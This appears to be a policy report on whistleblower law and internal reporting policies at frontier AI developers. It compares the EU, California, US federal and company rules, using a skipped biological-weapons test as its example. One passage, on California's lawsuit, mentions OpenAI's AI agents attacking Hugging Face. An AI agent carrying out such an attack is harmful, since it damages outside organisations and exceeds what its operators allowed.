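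The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and board members. It also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, which seems to include the staff of an outside evaluation firm. Colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report are protected too. LawAI thinks SB 53's lack of protection for relatives strongly deters reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

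The Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. Workers can report reasonable suspicions, including about breaches that are very likely to happen, so an evaluator in Dublin could report a company's plan to skip a test before the company skipped it. The Directive sets no minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify. However, the report must concern a breach, so the Directive doesn't cover a danger unrelated to EU law.

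This restriction may matter less than it appears, because the AI Act's duties are broad. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A worker who believes a test was too weak to catch anything can therefore argue that the company has broken the law. In California, the same worker would struggle to show a violation if the company had run the weak test as its framework described.

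Workers can use the company's internal channel or go straight to an authority. The Directive encourages them to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem effectively and they see no risk of retaliation, but protection does not depend on it. The Directive also treats a report to an EU body, including the European AI Office, like a report to a national authority. The AI Office opened its online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange further messages with the Office securely. In the tool's first eight months, before Article 87 applied, people whose reports concerned only the AI Act had confidentiality but no protection under the Directive.

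The Directive can also protect someone who goes to a journalist. The person must normally have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response, usually within three months. They can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also skip it if reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because officials might be colluding with the company.

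Whichever of these recipients they report to, workers need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. Their motives do not matter. If they go to court over harm they later suffer at work, they have to show only that they made the report and that the harm occurred. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had proper grounds. Workers have less to prove than at the first step in California, where the evaluator must show that her report contributed to the decision.

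The main limit is geographical. An employee in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but a European court probably could not then undo a dismissal under a Californian contract. British law covers staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

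### US securities law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

US federal law has no whistleblower statute for AI safety, so a worker has to frame the report around a subject that another law covers, most likely securities fraud. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, but it doesn't, it may have misled them about a risk to their money. The worker would then report the false statement to the authorities and use the skipped test as evidence.

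The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting fraud against shareholders or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It covers companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet and Meta, and others that have to file reports with the SEC. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. Workers can report to a federal agency, to Congress, to a supervisor, or to someone at the company with authority to investigate.

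The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is broader in one respect, because it can also apply to privately held companies, which must be honest with their investors too. But it protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), so an engineer who told only his manager would have no claim under Dodd-Frank. The law also lets a person whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. Few other laws give AI staff a financial reason to report, and rewards seemed to work best in the evidence on corporate fraud.

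In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers turned to securities law, complaining to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, it is not publicly known whether the SEC took any action. The complaint concerned what staff could tell the regulator, so it left open whether skipping a safety test can amount to fraud.

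A bill in the US Senate would let AI workers report safety concerns without having to present them as fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report breaches of federal law in the development or use of AI, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal the technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The danger need not involve an illegal act or 50 casualties. As introduced, the bill would let a worker who suffers retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and later sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay.

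In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Three workers and four recipients

The table applies the laws in force to the skipped test. It assumes that all three workers have good evidence and that the manager is the person's own boss.

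| Who reports | To a manager | To the attorney general | To an outside auditor | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator in California | Yes, under 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Yes, under 1107.1 and 1102.5 | No | No |
| Software engineer in California | Yes, under 1102.5 | Yes, under 1102.5 | No | No |
| Contractor in California | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | No, with the same exception | No | No |
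| Any of the three in the EU | Yes, if they use the company's reporting channel | Yes, though the recipient would be the AI Office or a national authority | Only if the auditor runs the company's reporting channel | Only on the Directive's conditions |

US securities law would add protection for these reports only if the company had also misled its investors, and even then it would not cover the report to the journalist. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors employed by Boeing who had spoken to a newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press.

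S. 1792 would matter most to the contractor, who would gain protection for reports to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the relevant responsibilities. The bill as introduced does not include auditors or journalists in its list of recipients.

None of these laws lists outside AI safety auditors as recipients of protected reports. A private auditor is not a government agency, has no authority over the developer's staff and is not one of their colleagues. The same seems to be true of an embedded evaluator, who may work alongside the staff but belongs to another organisation. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers themselves. If an outside evaluator reports the skipped test to the attorney general, the developer can respond by not renewing the contract.

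A worker may still have protection in a few situations. A federal body that examines the company, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appears to be a "federal authority" under SB 53, although no court has confirmed this. In the EU, a company can hire an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, and the Directive's preamble mentions auditors as an example. A report to the auditor through that channel would count as an internal report. Some laws that require audits, beginning with Illinois's, might also add their own protections.

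In California, the evaluator is safest if she reports the skipped test to her manager or the attorney general before she mentions it to the auditor. If the company punishes her, she can then argue that the earlier report contributed to the decision, and the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Reporting first does not make her conversation with the auditor a protected disclosure.

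OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 shows how difficult such a case could be, because they allegedly shared information with an outside safety organisation that is not on California's list of recipients. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes. If they had also reported a violation or a catastrophic danger to their managers, a court would have to decide whether that report contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI could then cite the alleged outside disclosure as an independent reason for dismissing them.

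### Lawsuits so far

No court appears to have ruled yet on a claim under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The closest case may be that of an engineer named Kim, who sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. According to Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), he joined xAI partly because Elon Musk's public warnings about AI led him to expect the company to take safety seriously. He alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He also says he lost equity as a result and is seeking compensatory and punitive damages, according to another law firm's summary, Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*.

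Press reports date Kim's dismissal to September 2025, more than three months before SB 53's protections took effect, so the case will probably test California's older laws. If Kim relies on section 1102.5, he will have to connect his concerns about Grok to a violation of the law at the time, when a developer could still legally ignore its own safety framework.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office.

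The state is not suing under whistleblower law, so the allegation about employees only supports its claims under other laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use it against a company that had broken the Labor Code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

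The complaint also shows why the attorney general might want to hear from staff. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Under section 1102.5, OpenAI employees in California can tell the state what they know if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Contractors who did the same would be taking a much greater risk.

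LawAI had doubted that the attorney general could do much about a danger that broke no law, because SB 53 gives him no clear mandate to intervene. Bonta's nuisance claim may provide one. He is asking the court to treat unsafe training and testing as a public nuisance in itself. If the court agrees, his office could act on a covered employee's warning about a catastrophic risk even when the company had fully followed its framework.

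## Writing a noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy

A company can use a noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy to protect reports that the law doesn't cover. It can promise contractors the protections that California gives only to employees, and it can commit to investigating breaches of its safety framework even when no one has broken a law. The policy also sets out who investigates a report, how fast, and what happens to a manager who punishes the person who made it.

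Such promises are weaker than a statute. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless it grants them explicitly and the employment contract does not cancel them. Contracts at US technology companies usually cancel them by preserving the company's freedom to dismiss staff at will.

The example of the skipped biological-weapons test shows how much depends on the policy's wording. On Monday, a researcher finds that the results folder for her company's newest model is empty. The safety framework requires the test before staff use the model, but several hundred engineers have been using it since Thursday. She wants the company to restrict the model until someone runs the test.

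### What the companies have published

Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers to publish their whistleblower policies but does not quite require it. As quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the measure's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the policy every year and making it readily available to them, "such as by publishing it on their website". A signatory could argue that posting the policy on its intranet is enough. But workers who read it there may leave a record, and outsiders can't review it for gaps.

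Some companies have resisted publishing their policies. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why its policy was private, xAI answered that it "only applies to xAI employees". Roughly the same is true of the policies that other companies publish. AIWI's founder told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. A better reason for caution is that critics may seize on an ambiguous phrase. A company worried about this could let an outside auditor read the policy and publish an opinion on it.

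In December 2025, Anthropic became the second major developer to publish a whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the document covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework, and that the company's policies on other misconduct stayed private. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) posted an update that added reporting channels and an informal way for staff to ask whether something might breach the RSP.

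Whether Google DeepMind has published a policy depends on what counts as one. In December 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as a sign of progress, according to Fortune (2025). In the same month, AIWI listed Google DeepMind among the companies that had published nothing or only fragments. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind said that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing.

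The table compares the main provisions. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from their own answers to that survey in November 2025. Meta did not take part, so its entry uses scores out of ten that the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave it in July 2025.

| Company and date | Is the policy public? | Does it cover a broken framework? | Deadlines | Reports to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
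| Anthropic, RSP of July 2026 and policy of March 2026 | Yes, for breaches of the RSP | Yes | "Promptly", in the RSP | No contract terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Yes | Only as a breach of company policy | None | Any agency that enforces the law |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, but usually without a formal investigation | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct, none for safety concerns | Any authority, with no need to tell OpenAI |
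| Google DeepMind, November 2025 | Google's code of conduct is, the internal policies are not | Yes | Apparently 7, 30 and 90 days | Protected, by its own account |
| Meta, July 2025 | Scored 8 for accessibility, though AIWI still counted it as unpublished in January 2026 | Scored 0 | Scored 10 for acknowledging reports within 7 days, 0 for feedback within 3 months | Scored 5 for information on outside channels |
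| xAI, November 2025 | No | No, only violations of law | None | Regulators only |

Microsoft was not in the survey. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, lets employees report concerns about the framework through the company's ordinary channels, anonymously if they wish.

In July 2025, OpenAI had the highest overall score for policy quality of any company rated, at 3.56, compared with 8.35 for ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. Anthropic has since published its policy and OpenAI has revised its own, so both would probably score higher now.

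A company with a good policy can still treat its critics badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore has three indicators for whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In the wider governance category, which also covers a company's structure and mandate, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

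### Who may report

The narrowest option is to protect only current employees. The company can protect them most easily because it controls their pay, duties and access. It has less power over how a staffing agency treats its own workers, and it may fear that a supplier will present a dispute over money as a safety report.

The case for a wider clause is that contractors and outside researchers do much of the testing. OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers employees, agents, interns, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under a footnote, however, extended workers should first tell their own employer about non-emergency problems that involve no OpenAI employee. The main definition omits former employees, although an appendix adds them for the EU. Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they also protect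 former employees, academic partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower.

Protection for people who help her raise a concern would matter to the researcher. An empty folder is weak evidence that no test was run, because somebody may have saved the results elsewhere. The contractor who runs the testing software could tell her that no test ever started, but he has a good reason not to reply if the policy covers only her. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who helps someone else raise a concern, so it would cover them both.

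A policy can promise a contractor that the company will not end the contract, ask the agency for a replacement or withdraw access because of a report. For an outside evaluation firm, the equivalent is a promise not to hold a report against it when the contract comes up for renewal. AIWI thought Anthropic's December 2025 policy seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, but planned to ask the company about the exact extent of that coverage.

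### Which reports count

Whoever sorts incoming reports can send the researcher's to the wrong people by miscategorizing it. The first policy OpenAI published (OpenAI, 2024) had two categories. OpenAI would investigate alleged misconduct, including violations of company policies on the safe development and testing of AI, and would send concerns about "business or policy decisions", including launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. The skipped test fits both categories. If the person sorting reports treats the researcher's report as a complaint about a launch, it goes back to the team that launched the model without the test.

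OpenAI's January 2026 revision improved on this in some ways and made it worse in another. AIWI welcomed a new category for AI safety concerns, with its own reporting route and clear examples. The first example is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. But under the policy, the review of a safety concern checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation.

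Misconduct does lead to an investigation, but OpenAI now lists breaches of its own safety policies as misconduct only if they are intentional. The 2024 version of the policy did not require intent. The researcher knows that the folder is empty, but she probably doesn't know whether a manager cancelled the test or forgot it. She would need an investigation to find out, and she may have to show intent to get one.

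She could get around this by reporting the skipped test as a violation of SB 53, since violations of law count as misconduct regardless of intent. An employee who has never read that law would not know to do so.

OpenAI has a serious reason for treating safety concerns differently. It explains in its policy that evaluating them takes a lot of context and that colleagues can disagree in good faith. If every researcher who lost an argument about a release could demand a formal investigation, managers would spend their time defending decisions and might stop inviting argument.

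A policy can respect this and still cover the skipped test if it separates questions of fact from questions of judgement. It can require an investigation whenever the company may not have done what the framework requires, whether or not the failure was intentional, and keep OpenAI's expert review for disputes about whether a test is strong enough. When a report could involve either kind of question, the company should investigate first, because it can usually settle the factual part by checking whether the test results exist.

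The clause should also list every document in which the company has made a safety commitment, so that it covers a breach of any of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to investigate potential noncompliance with "this policy", meaning the RSP. Anthropic deals with the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If it promises to run a test only in one of those frameworks, failure to run the test falls outside the RSP's noncompliance clause, although Anthropic's other policies may cover the breach.

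A reporting policy cannot make up for a framework that commits the company to little, because staff then have fewer breaches to report. Under the current RSP, the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are public goals and not "hard commitments". If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, so staff may use the model before the analysis appears. Anthropic defends this looser approach by arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

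The last choice is how sure a reporter must be to receive protection. OpenAI protects a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern needs more attention, and denies protection only for reports the person knows are false or misleading. The empty folder easily meets that standard. Anthropic's informal route would suit someone with less evidence, such as an engineer who isn't sure whether the framework requires the test at all. The policy should protect that engineer's question as fully as a report, because a manager could retaliate for either.

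### Channels and anonymity

Most of the policies offer several reporting channels. OpenAI's staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for potential violations of the RSP. Having several channels helps when a report made through one of them would go to the person accused, but it also makes it easier for a report to reach someone who doesn't know what to do with it. To address this, OpenAI has the first recipient pass on whatever they cannot resolve.

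Anonymous reports are harder to investigate because the investigator may have no way to ask the sender what they saw. OpenAI's hotline and NAVEX, the commercial system Anthropic uses, can both reduce this problem by letting investigators exchange messages with anonymous senders. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify the sender. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it accepts anonymous reports but did not specify any technical measures to protect them.

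Technical measures don't stop a manager from guessing who sent a report, especially if he remembers who argued for the test. OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had used the hotline anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version no longer contains that ban, although the company promises to respect requests for anonymity. Restoring the ban would let the company discipline a manager who tries to identify a whistleblower, even if he has not yet punished anybody.

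The investigator can also avoid revealing the researcher as his source by requesting the test results for every model that staff began to use that quarter, rather than asking for one model's records the day after her report. The missing file will then look like something he found himself.

### When the recipient is part of the problem

Companies often choose their legal department to receive reports. Lawyers know what the law requires, and they can often keep their advice confidential through attorney-client privilege. But the National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, warns staff that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not pass complaints on to the government. If the researcher later sues over retaliation, the company may use privilege to withhold the records of what its lawyers found.

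The Center goes further and advises staff to be very wary of internal channels in general. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. That figure doesn't show how risky internal reporting is, because most people start there anyway. About 75% of the Commission's successful cases in 2021 began with an internal report, so a safer internal channel would help a large share of those who speak up.

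OpenAI gave its Compliance team the central role in 2026. AIWI counted this as progress but could not tell how independent the team is from Legal, HR and the executives. In the policy, OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report. But the investigator later takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. If the report is about a skipped test, that manager could be the one who approved the release, so a second conflict check would be sensible then.

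Anthropic gives the job to its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who implements the framework. The RSO knows what the framework requires and has the authority to correct a breach. But he also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and makes the judgement calls on what the framework means. If he had approved the model's internal use, the researcher would be asking him to investigate his own decision, and he could answer that the framework didn't require the test.

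Anthropic has addressed part of this conflict. In December 2025, reports about the RSO went to the company's president. In the current RSP, the company promises a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. This is a clear improvement, but the clause does not require that director to be independent of management, and Anthropic's chief executive and president have both sat on its board. The clause also provides no special route for a report about the chief executive, who makes the final decisions on risk together with the RSO.

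A stronger clause would route reports by role, because a reporter often doesn't know who did what. Nobody who approved the model's use would handle a report about it, even if the reporter accuses nobody. Reports about the chief executive, the RSO or the head of Legal would go to a named director who is not an executive. An outside firm could also receive reports and forward them under fixed rules, though it knows less about AI and depends on the company for its fee. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 3 out of 10 for having an outsourced channel, and every other company 0.

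### Investigation and deadlines

All four companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questions in November 2025 claimed that their investigators could open a case against senior management and hire outside experts without approval, but readers can confirm little of this from the published policies. Outside experts matter for reports about AI because an HR investigator who sees a file named "bio_eval_final" may close the case without noticing that the test in it was run on a different model.

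Companies have reasons to avoid deadlines. Investigations vary, witnesses go on leave, and an investigator with a week left may close a difficult case too early. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI promised a timely process but set no deadlines. Under the current version, it aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. Anthropic promises in the RSP to investigate every noncompliance report "promptly". OpenAI's dates don't apply to safety concerns, so if the skipped test is put in that category, the researcher will have no missed date to complain about.

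Even 30 days would be too long in her case, because the model is already in use. A policy for frontier developers needs a separate, much shorter deadline for making things safe. The policy could require someone with the power to restrict the model to decide, within two working days, whether staff may keep using it during the investigation. That person would not have to decide who was at fault.

To meet managers' objection that any employee could then hold up a project by filing a report, the clause can let the team settle the matter at once by producing the test results. The delay lasts an hour if the team has them, and if it doesn't, the framework already required the company to wait. The deadline for the full investigation can then be longer. The most demanding option in the institute's survey was for the company to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach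 an outcome within 90, and to let the reporter go to regulators or other outsiders if it misses a deadline.

### The ban on retaliation and how to enforce it

Every policy bans retaliation, so the important details are how the company defines it and who decides whether it happened. OpenAI's fairly broad definition covers dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment, and a pattern of isolating someone or singling them out, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs to be able to manage a poor performer who once filed a report, but a vindictive manager will describe retaliation as performance management too.

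Suppose that three weeks after her report, the researcher loses access to unreleased models, and her manager says the company is tightening security. OpenAI's definition of retaliation doesn't mention access, though losing it could count as a reduction in her responsibilities. An AI company's policy should list loss of access, along with exclusion from projects, smaller equity awards and bad references, because staff and managers will look for their own situation on the list. OpenAI told the institute that the law already makes clear what counts as retaliation. That may be enough for a lawyer, but it doesn't much help a researcher who needs to know whether losing access counts.

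Deciding what happens if the manager breaks the rule is harder. In the November 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported that their policies set out disciplinary consequences for people who retaliate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reported a documented procedure for investigating retaliation claims. xAI reported neither. None of the four reported that its policy gives the victim of retaliation concrete remedies, such as reinstatement or compensation. The company may therefore dismiss the manager and still leave the researcher without her access or her job.

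At-will employment makes this gap worse. If the company dismisses her without giving a reason and a court decides that the policy was not a contract, her only remedy is what the statutes provide. AIWI criticises OpenAI for not including binding language that makes its policy's promises enforceable beyond those statutes, and for not telling staff that some of the promises may be voluntary.

Companies are reluctant to make promises against retaliation binding because an underperforming employee could file a report to avoid dismissal, and every later dispute might end in court. A compromise is to make dismissal harder without ruling it out. For twelve months after a report, any decision that harms the reporter would need written reasons and approval from someone outside her management chain. The company would have to show that it would have made the same decision without the report, much as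 SB 53 requires in court. If it couldn't, it would have to restore her job, access and equity. The promise should be in the employment contract or a separate signed agreement, with a sentence saying it overrides the at-will clause.

Twelve months is also the period for which the Future of Life Institute wants companies to check for retaliation after an investigation closes. In July 2025, no company scored above zero on this. OpenAI has since introduced a check for certain types of cases, but its policy says only that the company "may" make contact, and only 30 to 45 days after closing a case.

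A case at Alibaba shows why a 45-day follow-up period is too short. According to the Future of Life Institute, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in August 2021, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, then dismissed the employee in November, accusing her of spreading false information. A check 45 days after the manager's dismissal would probably have found her still employed. AI companies can use equity to retaliate even later, since a manager can wait for the next annual award.

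### Feedback, appeal and the board

After reporting the skipped test, the researcher needs to know whether the company confirmed the problem and whether it has now run the test. The company may have to withhold other details, such as whether anyone was disciplined, to protect people's privacy. OpenAI's 2024 policy left all feedback to the company's discretion. In its current policy, OpenAI promises to share the outcome of a misconduct case as openly as privacy and the law allow. For a safety concern, Compliance tells the reporter when the review has concluded. If the researcher heard only that the review was over, and nothing about the test, she would not know whether to take her concern further. AIWI also points out that the policy does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

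If the company tells the researcher that "appropriate stakeholders" made the decision, she may want someone else to review it. AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's 2026 policy, and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. In July 2025, all the companies scored zero for appeals, and even ISO 37002 scored only 4 out of 10. OpenAI warns staff that, because people can disagree in good faith, not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction, and a company could not function if every such disagreement went to the board. A narrow right of appeal would avoid this by letting the researcher appeal once, to a non-executive director, and only if the investigator overlooked evidence, had a conflict of interest or put the report in the wrong category. Her case might well qualify on the last ground.

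Some reports should reach the board even without an appeal. OpenAI has discretion to notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, and to escalate a safety concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has less discretion because it commits in the RSP to update the board every quarter on all reports of potential noncompliance, substantiated or not. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

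Discretion spares directors many trivial complaints, but it lets executives decide what the board learns about executives. Anthropic's quarterly rule is better on this point, because the update still includes reports that somebody wrongly dismissed. But a report may appear up to three months late, and by then a more capable model could have replaced the one in the example. The board could avoid that delay by asking for immediate notice of any report that a model went into use without first undergoing a required test, since such reports should be rare.

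The recipient's authority also matters, because a report to a committee that cannot stop a deployment without executives' agreement may lead only to a recommendation. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

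### The right to go outside

Nearly every company lets staff report to the authorities, and a policy that forbade it would conflict with the law. The policies differ in how much they encourage it. In 2024, OpenAI wrote only that it did not prohibit such reports. In the 2026 version, OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to contact an authority, that they need not notify the company first, and that it will protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith. It also directs them to the California attorney general's hotline for reports that OpenAI has failed to comply with SB 53. OpenAI still prefers to hear first so that it can fix problems early. That preference is reasonable, but requiring staff to notify the company first would give managers time to remove or alter evidence.

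Companies are much less willing to protect disclosures to journalists, campaigners or the public. Transformer describes executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI (2026) adds that its technology has implications for US national security, and still bans staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. A detailed account of how a model fails a biological-weapons test could help someone who wants to build a weapon. Critics reply that a worker may have nowhere else to go if the company and the regulator both ignore a danger. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave all seven companies it assessed zero for protecting responsible disclosure to the media in such cases.

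OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "full" when the Future of Life Institute asked whether they protect disclosures to external parties, which in the question included accredited journalists and civil-society groups. But OpenAI's note to its answer mentions only government agencies, and its current policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Anthropic comes closer to protecting public criticism. It promises in its RSP not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns, though a freedom to criticise is narrower than a freedom to publish confidential test results.

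A drafter could allow public disclosure as a last resort, on conditions like those in the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and limit it to what the public needs to know. The researcher could then reveal that the company had skipped the test and that the authorities had not responded, but not how the model works. OpenAI explains the Directive's conditions in its appendix for EU countries where it has at least 50 employees. If she works in one of those countries and the authorities don't respond, she may be able to tell a newspaper about the skipped test and keep her protection. If she worked in San Francisco, OpenAI could treat the same disclosure as a leak.

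## Removing contract terms that silence staff

A company's contracts may appear to forbid reports that its reporting policy allows. Staff sign some of these contracts when they join and others when they leave, often without a lawyer. Even a term that no court would enforce can prevent a report, because workers may not know it is void unless they pay for legal advice. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company.

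### How each term deters a report

Suppose the researcher who found the empty results folder resigns, and wants to report the skipped biological-weapons test from outside the company.

Her confidentiality agreement probably covers almost everything she learned at work, including the state of the folder and engineers' existing use of the model. The company needs such an agreement to protect its technology. But if the agreement has no exception for reports, describing the skipped test to any outsider would appear to breach it, and the company could sue her.

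A non-disparagement clause also forbids criticism based on public information, even if the criticism is true. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces OpenAI's clause, which covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party if they were reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Regulators and auditors are third parties, so the clause could have covered an accurate report to them about a skipped safety test.

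Some agreements bar workers from disclosing that the agreement exists, so outsiders may assume that a worker who stays silent has no complaints. An auditor who interviews her can't tell whether she has shared everything relevant or is barred from saying more.

A company can more easily carry out a threat to enforce terms that silence staff if the contract lets it cancel an employee's vested shares. To enforce an ordinary contract, the company has to sue and win. If it can cancel the shares, the employee has to sue instead, and she has less money to do so.

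An employee who waives her right to whistleblower awards, such as those the SEC pays, has one less reason to report, because she would run the same risk to her career with no chance of an award.

If a contract requires an employee to notify the company before speaking to a regulator, she loses her anonymity before the regulator has heard from her. If she also needs the company's consent, managers can refuse it.

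Forced arbitration, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, matters mainly after the company has retaliated against a whistleblower. Proceedings are usually confidential, so even if she wins, her former colleagues may never learn that the protection worked.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it later, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

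Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, refused to sign so that he could remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he believed this meant giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets. When he helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter that June, his only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that such agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. There might also have been little more to tell, and outsiders could not know which explanation was right.

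The day after the first story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Altman had signed incorporation documents with similar terms for the company that held the equity. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

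The documents also showed how OpenAI pressed people to sign. In two cases, it gave them seven days to review long, complex papers. When one former employee refused and found a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat. He could keep his equity but could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that a private company organises for its shareholders. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's equity while making the equity nearly impossible to sell.

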